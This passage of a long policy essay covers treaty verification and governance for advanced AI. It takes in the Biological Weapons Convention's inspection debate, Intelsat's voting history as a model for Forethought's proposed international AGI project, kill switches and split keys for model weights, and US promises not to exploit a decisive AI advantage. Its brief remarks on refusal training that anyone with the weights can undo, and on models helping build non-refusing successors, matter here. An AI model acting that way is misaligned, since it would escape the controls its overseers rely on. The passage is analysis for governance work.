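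Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, suspended that decision, and left in 2003. Inspection didn't prevent a North Korean bomb, but it made secret cheating harder to sustain and gave other countries a clearer warning.

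### The fight over inspections

After the Cold War, the convention's members tried to add the checks that the Americans and Soviets had left out. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 1999 the draft had sections on declarations, procedures for clarifying doubts, the protection of confidential information and a permanent organisation (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1999). The chairman's 2001 compromise text would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. It would also have allowed them to request an investigation of a country they suspected of cheating.

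The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said further redrafting wouldn't fix it. It objected that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

The first objection is strong. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a plant can destroy an illegal batch before inspectors arrive, so a clean inspection might reassure people too much. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a country has an illegal programme, and an inspection would miss such a programme 70% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. But a politician who wants good relations may treat the clean inspection as proof of innocence.

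Commercial secrets were also a real concern, especially for the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. A drug company can spend years improving a strain of bacteria, and an inspector could carry it away in a test tube. But inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a separate treaty, have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997, and companies can cover equipment or limit sampling. The need to protect commercial secrets is therefore more a reason for careful inspection rules than a reason to have no inspections.

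Supporters of the protocol could reply that repeated inspections can deter a government even if each one is weak. If a yearly inspection has a 30% chance of finding a programme, the chance that at least one of four inspections finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which is above the two thirds needed to deter the government in the example. This assumes that the inspections are independent, but a cover story that fools inspectors once may fool them every year.

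They could also point to Iraq, where UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, because Iraq had just lost a war. The inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported tons of material for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals needed. In 1995, after four years of inspections, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors didn't need to find a bomb, because they had the right to ask for an explanation and Iraq's answers didn't match its records.

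The United States had other secrets besides vaccines. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the government had secretly tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial parts. Officials described both projects as defensive research, which the treaty allows. They may well have been right, but other countries had no way to check, and a similar project in Russia would have alarmed Washington.

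The protocol was probably too weak to expose a determined cheat quickly, but it was still better than having no protocol, which was the result of rejecting it. The rejection protected American secrets, but it also left Russia's military laboratories closed to inspectors.

### The talks in 2026

Members began a new round of talks after a conference in 2022. The talks cover seven subjects, including verification, scientific cooperation and help for countries under attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members made some progress on a body to review new science at the ninth and penultimate session, in August. They still disagreed strongly about controls on exporting biological materials. By 1 September they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a conference in 2027.

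A new organisation wouldn't necessarily be able to inspect anyone. Kazakhstan (2024) proposed an agency that would help members in danger and assist with investigations, but the Security Council would still decide whether to investigate an alleged breach, so the veto would remain. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system for verifying the convention. Such a system might spot suspicious purchases of equipment, much as the inspectors did in Iraq, but someone would still have to get into the laboratory. (Checks on AI development would face a similar problem, since the same data centre can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.)

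### What the ban achieved anyway

No government today openly says that it has biological weapons or wants them. Nixon's decision and disgust at the weapons deserve some of the credit, but the treaty turned one president's choice into a rule that later presidents inherited. It also made things harder for countries that cheated. Zilinskas says the Soviet Union classified its germ programme even more highly than its nuclear one because the germ programme was illegal. He found no mention of biological weapons in two volumes of interviews with senior Soviet military planners conducted after the Cold War. If many of the planners didn't know about the weapons, the army would have found them hard to use well.

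The treaty also requires members to ban these weapons at home. Britain did so in 1974 and the United States in 1989, both with a maximum penalty of life in prison. A police officer with a warrant can search a private laboratory on suspicion, which no foreign inspector can do under the convention. The ban is therefore binding on terrorists and reckless companies and fairly easy to check, at least where the police are competent.

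The ban is much weaker against a government that breaks it, because that government controls the police. South Africa joined the convention in 1975, and in the 1980s its army set up a secret programme, Project Coast, that worked on poisons and germs for use against opponents of apartheid. In 1993 parliament passed the *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act*, with the convention's text attached as a schedule. The programme came to light mainly through domestic investigations as apartheid ended. Prosecutors later tried its director, Wouter Basson, for murder, fraud and drug offences, and a judge acquitted him in 2002.

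## Junior partners in an American-led project: Intelsat and its proposed AI successors

Members of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, could leave on three months' notice, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention can. They could also see most of what the organisation did. But in 1964 the United States had more votes than all the other members combined, and it controlled the only Western rockets that could launch a rival network. The others joined anyway, with an American promise to renegotiate, and seven years later they got much better terms. Some researchers now propose developing AI through a similar organisation, but its junior partners would find it harder to leave.

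### The terms of 1964

In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and communications satellites were one of the few areas where the Americans were ahead. The next year Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global system with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build their own system but realised that their technology was too far behind, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for early talks with the Europeans, noted that no other country had developed and launched such satellites, though the Soviet Union probably could.

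Each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The negotiators based these shares on how much telephone traffic they expected each member to send by satellite. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the shares of the 19 original countries.

| Members | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
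| Britain | 8.4% |
| France and West Germany | 6.1% each |
| Twelve smaller European members | 9.9% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

Ordinary decisions took a simple majority, so the Americans could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed another 12.5 points beyond the Americans' 61. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5 of these, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. A united Europe could therefore block a decision, but Italy and Switzerland together had 4.2 points, enough to pass one that the rest of Europe opposed. For the most urgent decisions about the first global network, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply that many without Europe, so Europe could delay a satellite by two months but couldn't stop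 it.

New members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, which looks like a slip, because the American share could then have fallen to 49.9%. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system, so it drafted the budgets and compared the bids for contracts. The other members had some protection against abuse. COMSAT needed their approval for any contract above $500,000, and they could inspect its accounts of the costs it charged to the project. They also got satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of inventions from the project's contracts.

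The partners' main protection was the promise to renegotiate. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and anyone could see whether it met that deadline. But the agreement settled little about what the conference should decide. The 1964 terms would stay in force until the members replaced them, so a deadlock would favour the Americans. Forethought reports that all sides expected Europe's bargaining position to improve with time, and that the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

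### What the partners gained in 1971

The United States wanted to change little. According to the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, it proposed keeping COMSAT as manager, at least for the time being, and adding an assembly of members that would be "generally of low key importance". The final agreement, INTELSAT (1971), changed considerably more.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, in force from 1973 |
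|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or all but three board members |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |
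| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority. But a decision could also pass, regardless of vote shares, if all but three of the board's roughly twenty members agreed. The others could therefore overrule the United States if no more than two members sided with it, which had been impossible before.

The industrial benefits shifted more slowly than the votes. Around 1972, Americans supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money in the United States because American companies were still the strongest bidders.

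### Did the prospect of European satellites change the terms?

Europe's hopes of building its own satellites gave the Americans a reason to compromise. France and Germany were developing one, Symphonie, partly to strengthen their position in the talks. But when the negotiators agreed on the text in May 1971, no European rocket had put a communications satellite into orbit, and European governments didn't firmly decide to build a joint satellite until that December.

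Washington also limited their options by controlling access to its rockets. Rostow (1967), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, told American agencies they could refuse satellite technology and launches to countries that would use them against the single global system. Officials didn't have to believe what a country said about its plans. In *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management called launches "the one area" where the United States could protect Intelsat. The office opposed helping even Canada with a domestic satellite before the conference unless there were safeguards for Intelsat, because France would immediately ask for the same help.

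In January 1971 the State Department was also trying to persuade Europe to join the next American space programme and give up its own rocket. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told COMSAT's president that the United States would promise in return to launch any regional satellite that two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved. He added that there was "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected that the satellite would harm Intelsat, so the Americans expected to control which satellites the promise covered.

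Europe's joint rocket failed, so France and Germany turned to NASA to launch their two Symphonie satellites, which went up from Florida in 1974 and 1975. The makers had intended Symphonie to compete with Intelsat, but NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* also describes the American ban on commercial use.

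Since Europe couldn't yet leave, something else must explain part of the American retreat, and the most obvious candidate is the Cold War. Grosselin argues that three American administrations put cooperation, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit. In 1968 the Soviet Union proposed a rival network, Intersputnik, which would have competed more easily with an Intelsat that looked like an American company. By the time of the talks Intelsat had some 69 members, who wanted an international organisation and not an American-dominated one, as the American delegate Abbott Washburn recalls in Comsat History's *Abbott Washburn*. Most of them had no prospect of building satellites, but they could all take part in the conference the United States had promised.

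The Americans also had less to lose by giving up control once they had got much of what they wanted. They had chosen the type of satellite that suited poor countries and the military, and the network had reached every continent in time for the 1969 moon landing.

The prospect of European satellites is probably the best explanation for the rule on separate systems, because only countries that might build such a system needed the rule. The limit on American votes resulted more from the size of the membership and the conference itself than from that prospect.

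American control over launches kept Europe dependent for some years, but it also gave Europe a reason to build a better rocket. European governments approved Ariane in 1973, and it first flew in 1979. Eutelsat, a European regional network, launched its first satellite in 1983. The Europeans stayed in Intelsat throughout. They could hedge this way because the 1971 agreement let a member own a competing system without giving up its seat.

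### Forethought's project for AI

Forethought's 2025 report recommended Intelsat as a model but didn't say whether an international AI project was a good idea. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports such a project and includes a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

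The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model outside the project without its approval and oversight.

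Other countries could join by buying shares. Those that stayed out but respected the limit would be "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project's AI would not violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

The project is meant to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, and to give its members enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress. Its author has become more hesitant about it since the first draft, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

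### What a minority with 48% can block

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Votes would be allocated according to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company to choose, what values the AI should have, when to release a model, and whether to change the treaty. All other decisions would need a simple majority. The table assumes that countries buy all the available shares and that every share carries a vote.

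| Who votes yes | Votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes | Six of nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | yes | no | no |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62% | yes | no | no |
| United States and the other eight founders | 67% | yes | yes | yes |
| United States and everyone except the other founders | 85% | yes | yes | no |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | no | no | yes |

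Under a simple majority, the countries that share 48% of the votes can neither pass nor block anything. Under the two-thirds rule, they can block a decision with more than 33.3 points, about seven-tenths of their votes. The countries outside the founding group have only 33 points between them, so they need at least one founder to block a decision.

The minority's position gets worse if some shares carry no vote. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so the 10% for countries in good standing may carry no vote. If it doesn't, and companies bought 12 of the 23 points on sale as non-voting shares, only 78 voting points would be left, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them. Without the 10%, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, before anyone bought the 23%, which is when the project would choose its company and first set its AI's values.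 Requiring two-thirds of all shares, sold or not, would prevent the United States from reaching the threshold alone.

The founders' vote is therefore a much better safeguard. Any four founders could block a major decision, even if together they held only about 7.5% of the shares. But this rule appears only in Forethought's summary of the proposal. The draft treaty at the end requires two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' vote, so the partners would lose their best protection.

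The partners' power to block decisions also has limits. Releasing a model is a major decision but continuing to train one isn't, so the Americans could keep training against the wishes of all their partners. The partners could try to write conditions for a pause into the project's safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and they would do best to insist on those conditions before paying. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so if the United States broke it, the others would need American votes to enforce it.

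### Law, inspection and locks

Treaty law would set the voting rules, the profit shares, the limit on outside training and the requirement that half of the project's computers be outside the United States. A treaty obligation still isn't worth much if nobody can enforce it. Intelsat's members planned an independent tribunal for legal disputes, but Forethought's draft has no court.

Inspectors could check the limit on training fairly well. A chip like Nvidia's H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 290,000 of them for 100 days. They would draw some 400 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, and a lower limit would be harder to check. The draft also requires that the AI have no secret loyalty to one country, and checking that is far beyond what anyone can do reliably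 today.

Forethought adds two protections that don't depend on courts or votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the key to the model's encrypted weights. Decrypting the weights would require the parts held by six of the nine founders.

Mathematicians have a way to split a key like this. In a simple version with three holders, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the secret is 7, and the holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7, but one holder can't find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. When six of nine holders are needed, a more complicated curve replaces the line.

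This protects a stored model better than one in use. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the computers would be in the United States, where the government could seize them and try to copy the weights. The partners could prevent that by using the switches in time. But the switches are too drastic for smaller breaches, since no partner would shut down a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars over late profit payments. Forethought also suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

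### Leaving after giving up frontier training

Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice once they had settled their debts. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country can't unilaterally leave a treaty that lacks one unless the members meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave.

Even if the others let a member leave, it would have two poor choices. It could leave and keep respecting the training limit, in which case it would probably keep its good standing but lose its vote and its right to buy the best chips. Or it could start training its own frontier models and lose all AI-related trade. By then its researchers might have moved to the project or to other work, and it would have gone years without practice at the largest training runs.

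Most of the junior founders have no leading AI company, so by joining they would mainly give up the chance to build one. Their bargaining power comes mostly from the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which nobody else can currently replace. But the project is also meant to secure those supplies for the United States. A partner can't take back chips that the Americans already have, so it has the most bargaining power before it signs. Forethought sensibly advises the other democracies to form a coalition first, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks.

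The promise to renegotiate would be worth less than it was in 1964. Intelsat's partners could expect to be stronger by the time of the conference. Under Forethought's draft, the permanent terms could wait until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the AI partners might be much weaker, because the United States could have the world's most powerful technology on its territory. They would then be like a minority that accepted a new state before the state had an army. Forethought's 2025 report concedes that if the United States' lead were growing, it might not want to give up later influence in return for early control.

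### Shares that anyone can sell

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes giving foreigners a stake without a new treaty organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government, probably the American one, would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the present situation, and therefore quicker to set up than an international project.

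A shareholder can leave by selling, without anyone's permission. This protects investors who see trouble coming before the market does. Suppose a share is worth 100, and investors learn of a one-in-five chance that the government will seize most of the foreign shareholders' profits, cutting the share's value to 30. The price falls to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86. An investor who sells now loses 14, but one who waits until the government acts loses 70.

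Selling shares does little to punish the company, because somebody else buys them and the company keeps the money it has already raised. A large sell-off would make new capital more expensive, which matters to a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars, but matters less once its AI earns enough to pay for itself.

Foreigners might also own much of the company but have little control over it. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If foreigners held 600 shares of the first class and Americans held 399 of the second and one of the third, the foreigners would get 60% of the profits but under 11% of the votes. The American government could still restrict what the company sold abroad, and dividends are a poor substitute for access if a country's banks need the latest model to defend themselves against hackers.

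To protect foreign shareholders, Bostrom relies mainly on wealthy and powerful Americans, who would own the same shares and would resist an attack on property rights. That should work against nationalisation, which would hurt those Americans too, but less well against a measure aimed only at foreigners. He would also put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort.

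For a junior partner, the biggest advantage of Bostrom's proposal over Forethought's project is that a country can buy shares without having to stop training its own models. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China would probably keep training theirs, though perhaps with less urgency. Countries would therefore keep their outside option, but the race that Forethought's ban is meant to stop would also continue.

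### What countries without a frontier developer can do now

The cheapest protection is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one was about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. A three-month delay hardly matters to a hospital or a tax office, but half a year matters more to a bank whose attackers may have the newer model.

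Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. This is an advantage over American models on American servers, as the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. But a country that relies on open models needs someone to keep publishing them. The best open models are Chinese, so the country may only be exchanging dependence on the United States for dependence on China. Both estimates also compare only models on the market, and the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

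National data centres help a country run these models and adapt them to its own language and laws. The government can keep the models running during a dispute, at least until the chips wear out. It will then need new chips, and the United States can restrict exports of the best ones much as it once restricted satellite launches.

Governments can also use their voice. In September 2026 a declaration at the United Nations called for an international AI regulator, while Washington took a different course with its voluntary accord. The declaration goes well beyond the UN's 2024 report on AI, which, as Bostrom notes, proposed a scientific panel, training programmes and better coordination. A regulator could do useful work outside the United States, but it couldn't inspect the leading American companies without Washington's permission.

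Open models, national computing and foreign shares make a broken promise less harmful and a bad offer easier to refuse. To leave altogether, a country would need a steady supply of frontier models that no dominant party could cut off, and only a coalition of rich countries is likely to manage that. Forethought mentions Airbus, which European countries created partly to avoid depending on an American monopoly and which now has more than half of its market. Ariane is a less encouraging precedent, because it took six years to get from approval to a first flight. At that pace, a coalition that started in 2027 would have its first model in 2033. The coalition would therefore have to start long before its members wanted to leave, but members of the project Forethought proposes would have promised not to start such an effort.

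## An American promise not to exploit an AI lead

America's partners in Forethought's project would have votes and would each hold part of a key, but China and Russia would have neither. If American companies built AI far ahead of everyone else's, both countries would depend on the United States not to use it against them, and no court or contract would protect them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise in advance not to exploit such a lead.

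Under this narrow promise, the United States could still out-compete its rivals but could not threaten their survival as states, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". It would have to keep the promise even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely.

Nobody knows whether AI can provide such an advantage, but rivals might be frightened enough to act anyway. A government that expects to be at America's mercy in three years may prefer to attack American data centres now, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest therefore see the promise as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

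A rival state can't protect itself by leaving, as a merchant can by avoiding a dishonest city. Ending trade with the United States wouldn't protect China from a superior weapon. Its alternatives to trusting the promise are to race, to sabotage the American effort or to go to war. All of these work best before the advantage arrives, so China, like Croatia's Serbs, would have to choose while the other side was still keeping its word.

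American companies, not the government, are building the AI, but Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what it needs from the companies and rivals may assume that the two work together. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind is based in London.

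### Larger gains and different leaders

The first obstacle is that a decisive AI lead would weaken the penalties for breaking the promise. A country that breaks its word today loses trade, allies and reputation. With a decisive lead it would need allies much less, and if AI also made it far richer, penalties that seem enormous now would seem small. Suppose the United States pledged $1 trillion as a guarantee, about 3% of its yearly output. If AI multiplied that output by ten, the guarantee would be only about 0.3% of it.

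Patell and Guest call the second obstacle the type shift. The president who makes the promise may be sincere, but someone else may be in office when the advantage arrives, and even the same person may want different things once nobody can resist. In their model, the rival fears that a restrained government will turn aggressive with probability p. It refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V,

where c is what a war would cost the rival and V is what it would lose by being trampled. If c is 20 and V is 100, the limit is 0.2. Now suppose that each presidential election brings a one-in-ten chance that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one for good. After three elections the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the rival was sure that the advantage would arrive by then, it would attack a government it knew to be honest.

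### Costs that an aggressor would pay too

Because a promise is easy to make, a government can back it with a cost. Patell and Guest sort such costs into four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows to respect rivals' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to |
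| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | It pays for research on making AI models obey limits | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | It keeps funding that research for years | The same, and it would want the research anyway |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | It keeps many of its AI chips in a foreign country | It may be able to take them back by force |

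Costly signals normally expose liars, but sunk and installment costs fail here because a government that is lying gains most from being believed. Suppose a war now would cost the United States 20, and that dominating the world is worth 500 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to convince its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 520, because peace also gives it time to win the 500. The aggressive government will therefore pay any price the restrained one will, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it paid.

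With tied hands or a reducible cost, only a government that breaks its promise ends up bearing the penalty. A restrained government can accept a penalty of any size because it doesn't expect to incur it. Patell and Guest show that the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 500 in the example. Even an aggressive government then keeps its word, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. But it is difficult to find a penalty that large that somebody could still impose on the most powerful country in history.

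One option, suggested by Patell and Guest, is a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate. The law would need careful wording, because a bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. The president can also limit reports on some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Even a well-drafted law would only give Congress a chance to object, which it might not want to do if the attack seemed likely to succeed.

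Chips abroad are a more interesting guarantee. The United States would house them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and if it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A cash deposit has to be returned at some point, and an aggressor could wait until then to attack. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them. To recover them by force, it would have to attack its rival and the host at once. But a tenth of its chips would be too small a guarantee, and I doubt any president would agree to put most of them within reach of a foreign police force.

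The penalty could also be automatic. If sensors detected an American first strike, they would cut power to important military data centres without a human decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a somewhat similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm from the sensors could disable America's defences, and an enemy who learned to fake the signal could disable them on purpose.

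### Removing the option

Patell and Guest call a step a "foreclosure guarantee" if it would make trampling difficult or impossible, even if a later president wanted to do it. For example, the government could require every American AI model to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers would write this rule into the model's specification, the document that describes how they want the model to behave.

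The requirement would have some value as a statement of intent, but it wouldn't be a guarantee. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model weights can easily undo the training. A rival would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection and that no secret model existed. A model that refuses to design a weapon might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse, or invent something harmless that engineers later turn into a weapon. Developers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but then they would be building AI whose goals nobody could correct, which is dangerous if those goals turn out to be wrong.

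The American government's recent conduct also makes such a promise harder to believe. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on two limits, so foreign governments are unlikely to believe that the Pentagon would welcome a model that refused its orders.

Another kind of guarantee would limit what the weapons themselves can do. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The United States would have reason to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself over Chinese territory is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But the shields would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and China would have to be sure that the United States wasn't also building ordinary missiles.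 Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

### When partial reassurance is enough

So far we have assumed that the rival is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage. Real governments have doubts about this, and Patell and Guest argue that a much weaker promise may be enough when the rival is unsure.

In the illustrative numbers below, the rival again loses 100 if it is trampled and 20 if there is a war, so it strikes first if it thinks the risk of being trampled is above 0.2. The rival estimates this risk by multiplying the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States gets it, and that the United States exploits it.

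| What the rival believes | Possible | US gets it | US exploits it | Risk | Strikes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals of restraint | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | yes |
| Signals are partly convincing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | no |
| Signals also suggest that the advantage is near | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.245 | yes |
| No signals, but more doubt about the technology | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.144 | no |
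| The advantage is certain | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The second row is encouraging because the rival holds back even though it still thinks the United States is as likely as not to trample it. It would hold back at any probability of being trampled up to two thirds. The promise may not have to last forever, since the rival might expect to catch up within a few years.

However, a signal can backfire, as in the third row, because new rules for AI weapons are a sign that such weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest mention this risk but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because a rule about new weapons is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That seems right for a routine change to Pentagon procedure, but less so for a switch that can turn off military data centres.

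The threshold of 0.2 also assumes that a strike would work. If a strike had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the rival would attack only if it saw a risk above 0.4. The rival might also lose far more than 20 in a war between nuclear powers. These considerations make a first strike less likely than the table suggests. But frightened officials with poor intelligence would choose the numbers, and in the second row an error of a few hundredths in each could change the decision.

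### Threatening sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) don't believe such promises can work. They write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which each power threatens to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that the means could include cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on their power supplies.

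This approach lets a state rely on its own capabilities instead of its rival's goodwill. Data centres for the most advanced AI are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and the supply of chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would provoke them and to begin with minor sabotage as a warning. Their main example of a provocation is AI research with no human involvement.

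States would have trouble seeing when a rival had reached that point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they might miss real progress, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI progress at the company had sped up. A spy agency might steal better documents, but it would have nobody to ask about them.

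Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They add that vague warnings can still deter, since no enemy has used a cyberattack to black out the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what the response would be. Both replies have some merit, but automated research happens inside a building, so it is harder to notice than a blackout.

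Deterrence by sabotage also requires a promise of restraint. If the United States expects China to attack its data centres even if it holds back, it gains nothing by holding back. China would have to convince the United States that it would leave a cautious project alone, and China's leaders can change their minds too. Deterrence by sabotage therefore still requires trust, although China may find its promise easier to keep because attacking a harmless project would risk retaliation from an equal.

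### Keeping the advantage from arising

Other proposals would prevent anyone from getting a decisive advantage. One is to preserve a balance, for instance with hardware that stops the leading country from turning its AI into new weapons. A rough balance may already exist. Critics of Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a short lead into a decisive one. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a country that began automating research three months before its rival would gain two and a half years' worth of progress before the rival began.

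Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, would go further and postpone superintelligence until someone can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI applications. No country would have to promise not to exploit superintelligence. But every member would have to give up the advantage it could bring, and each would worry that another was secretly cheating, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

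The problem would also shrink if a decisive advantage proved impossible. Patell and Guest take this possibility seriously because a country with nuclear weapons can retaliate. If an enemy still had 100 warheads after an American first strike, and American defences had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce that chance to about 1%, the defences would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each warhead, and no president could test them properly beforehand.

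If foreign leaders found this argument convincing, they would have less reason to strike first, as in the fourth row of the table. American leaders currently encourage the opposite belief. President Trump told reporters in November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). He could reassure China a little, without giving anything up, by not saying so.

### What inspectors could check

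In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways the United States and China could check on each other. They assume that a cheater would have all the resources of a state.

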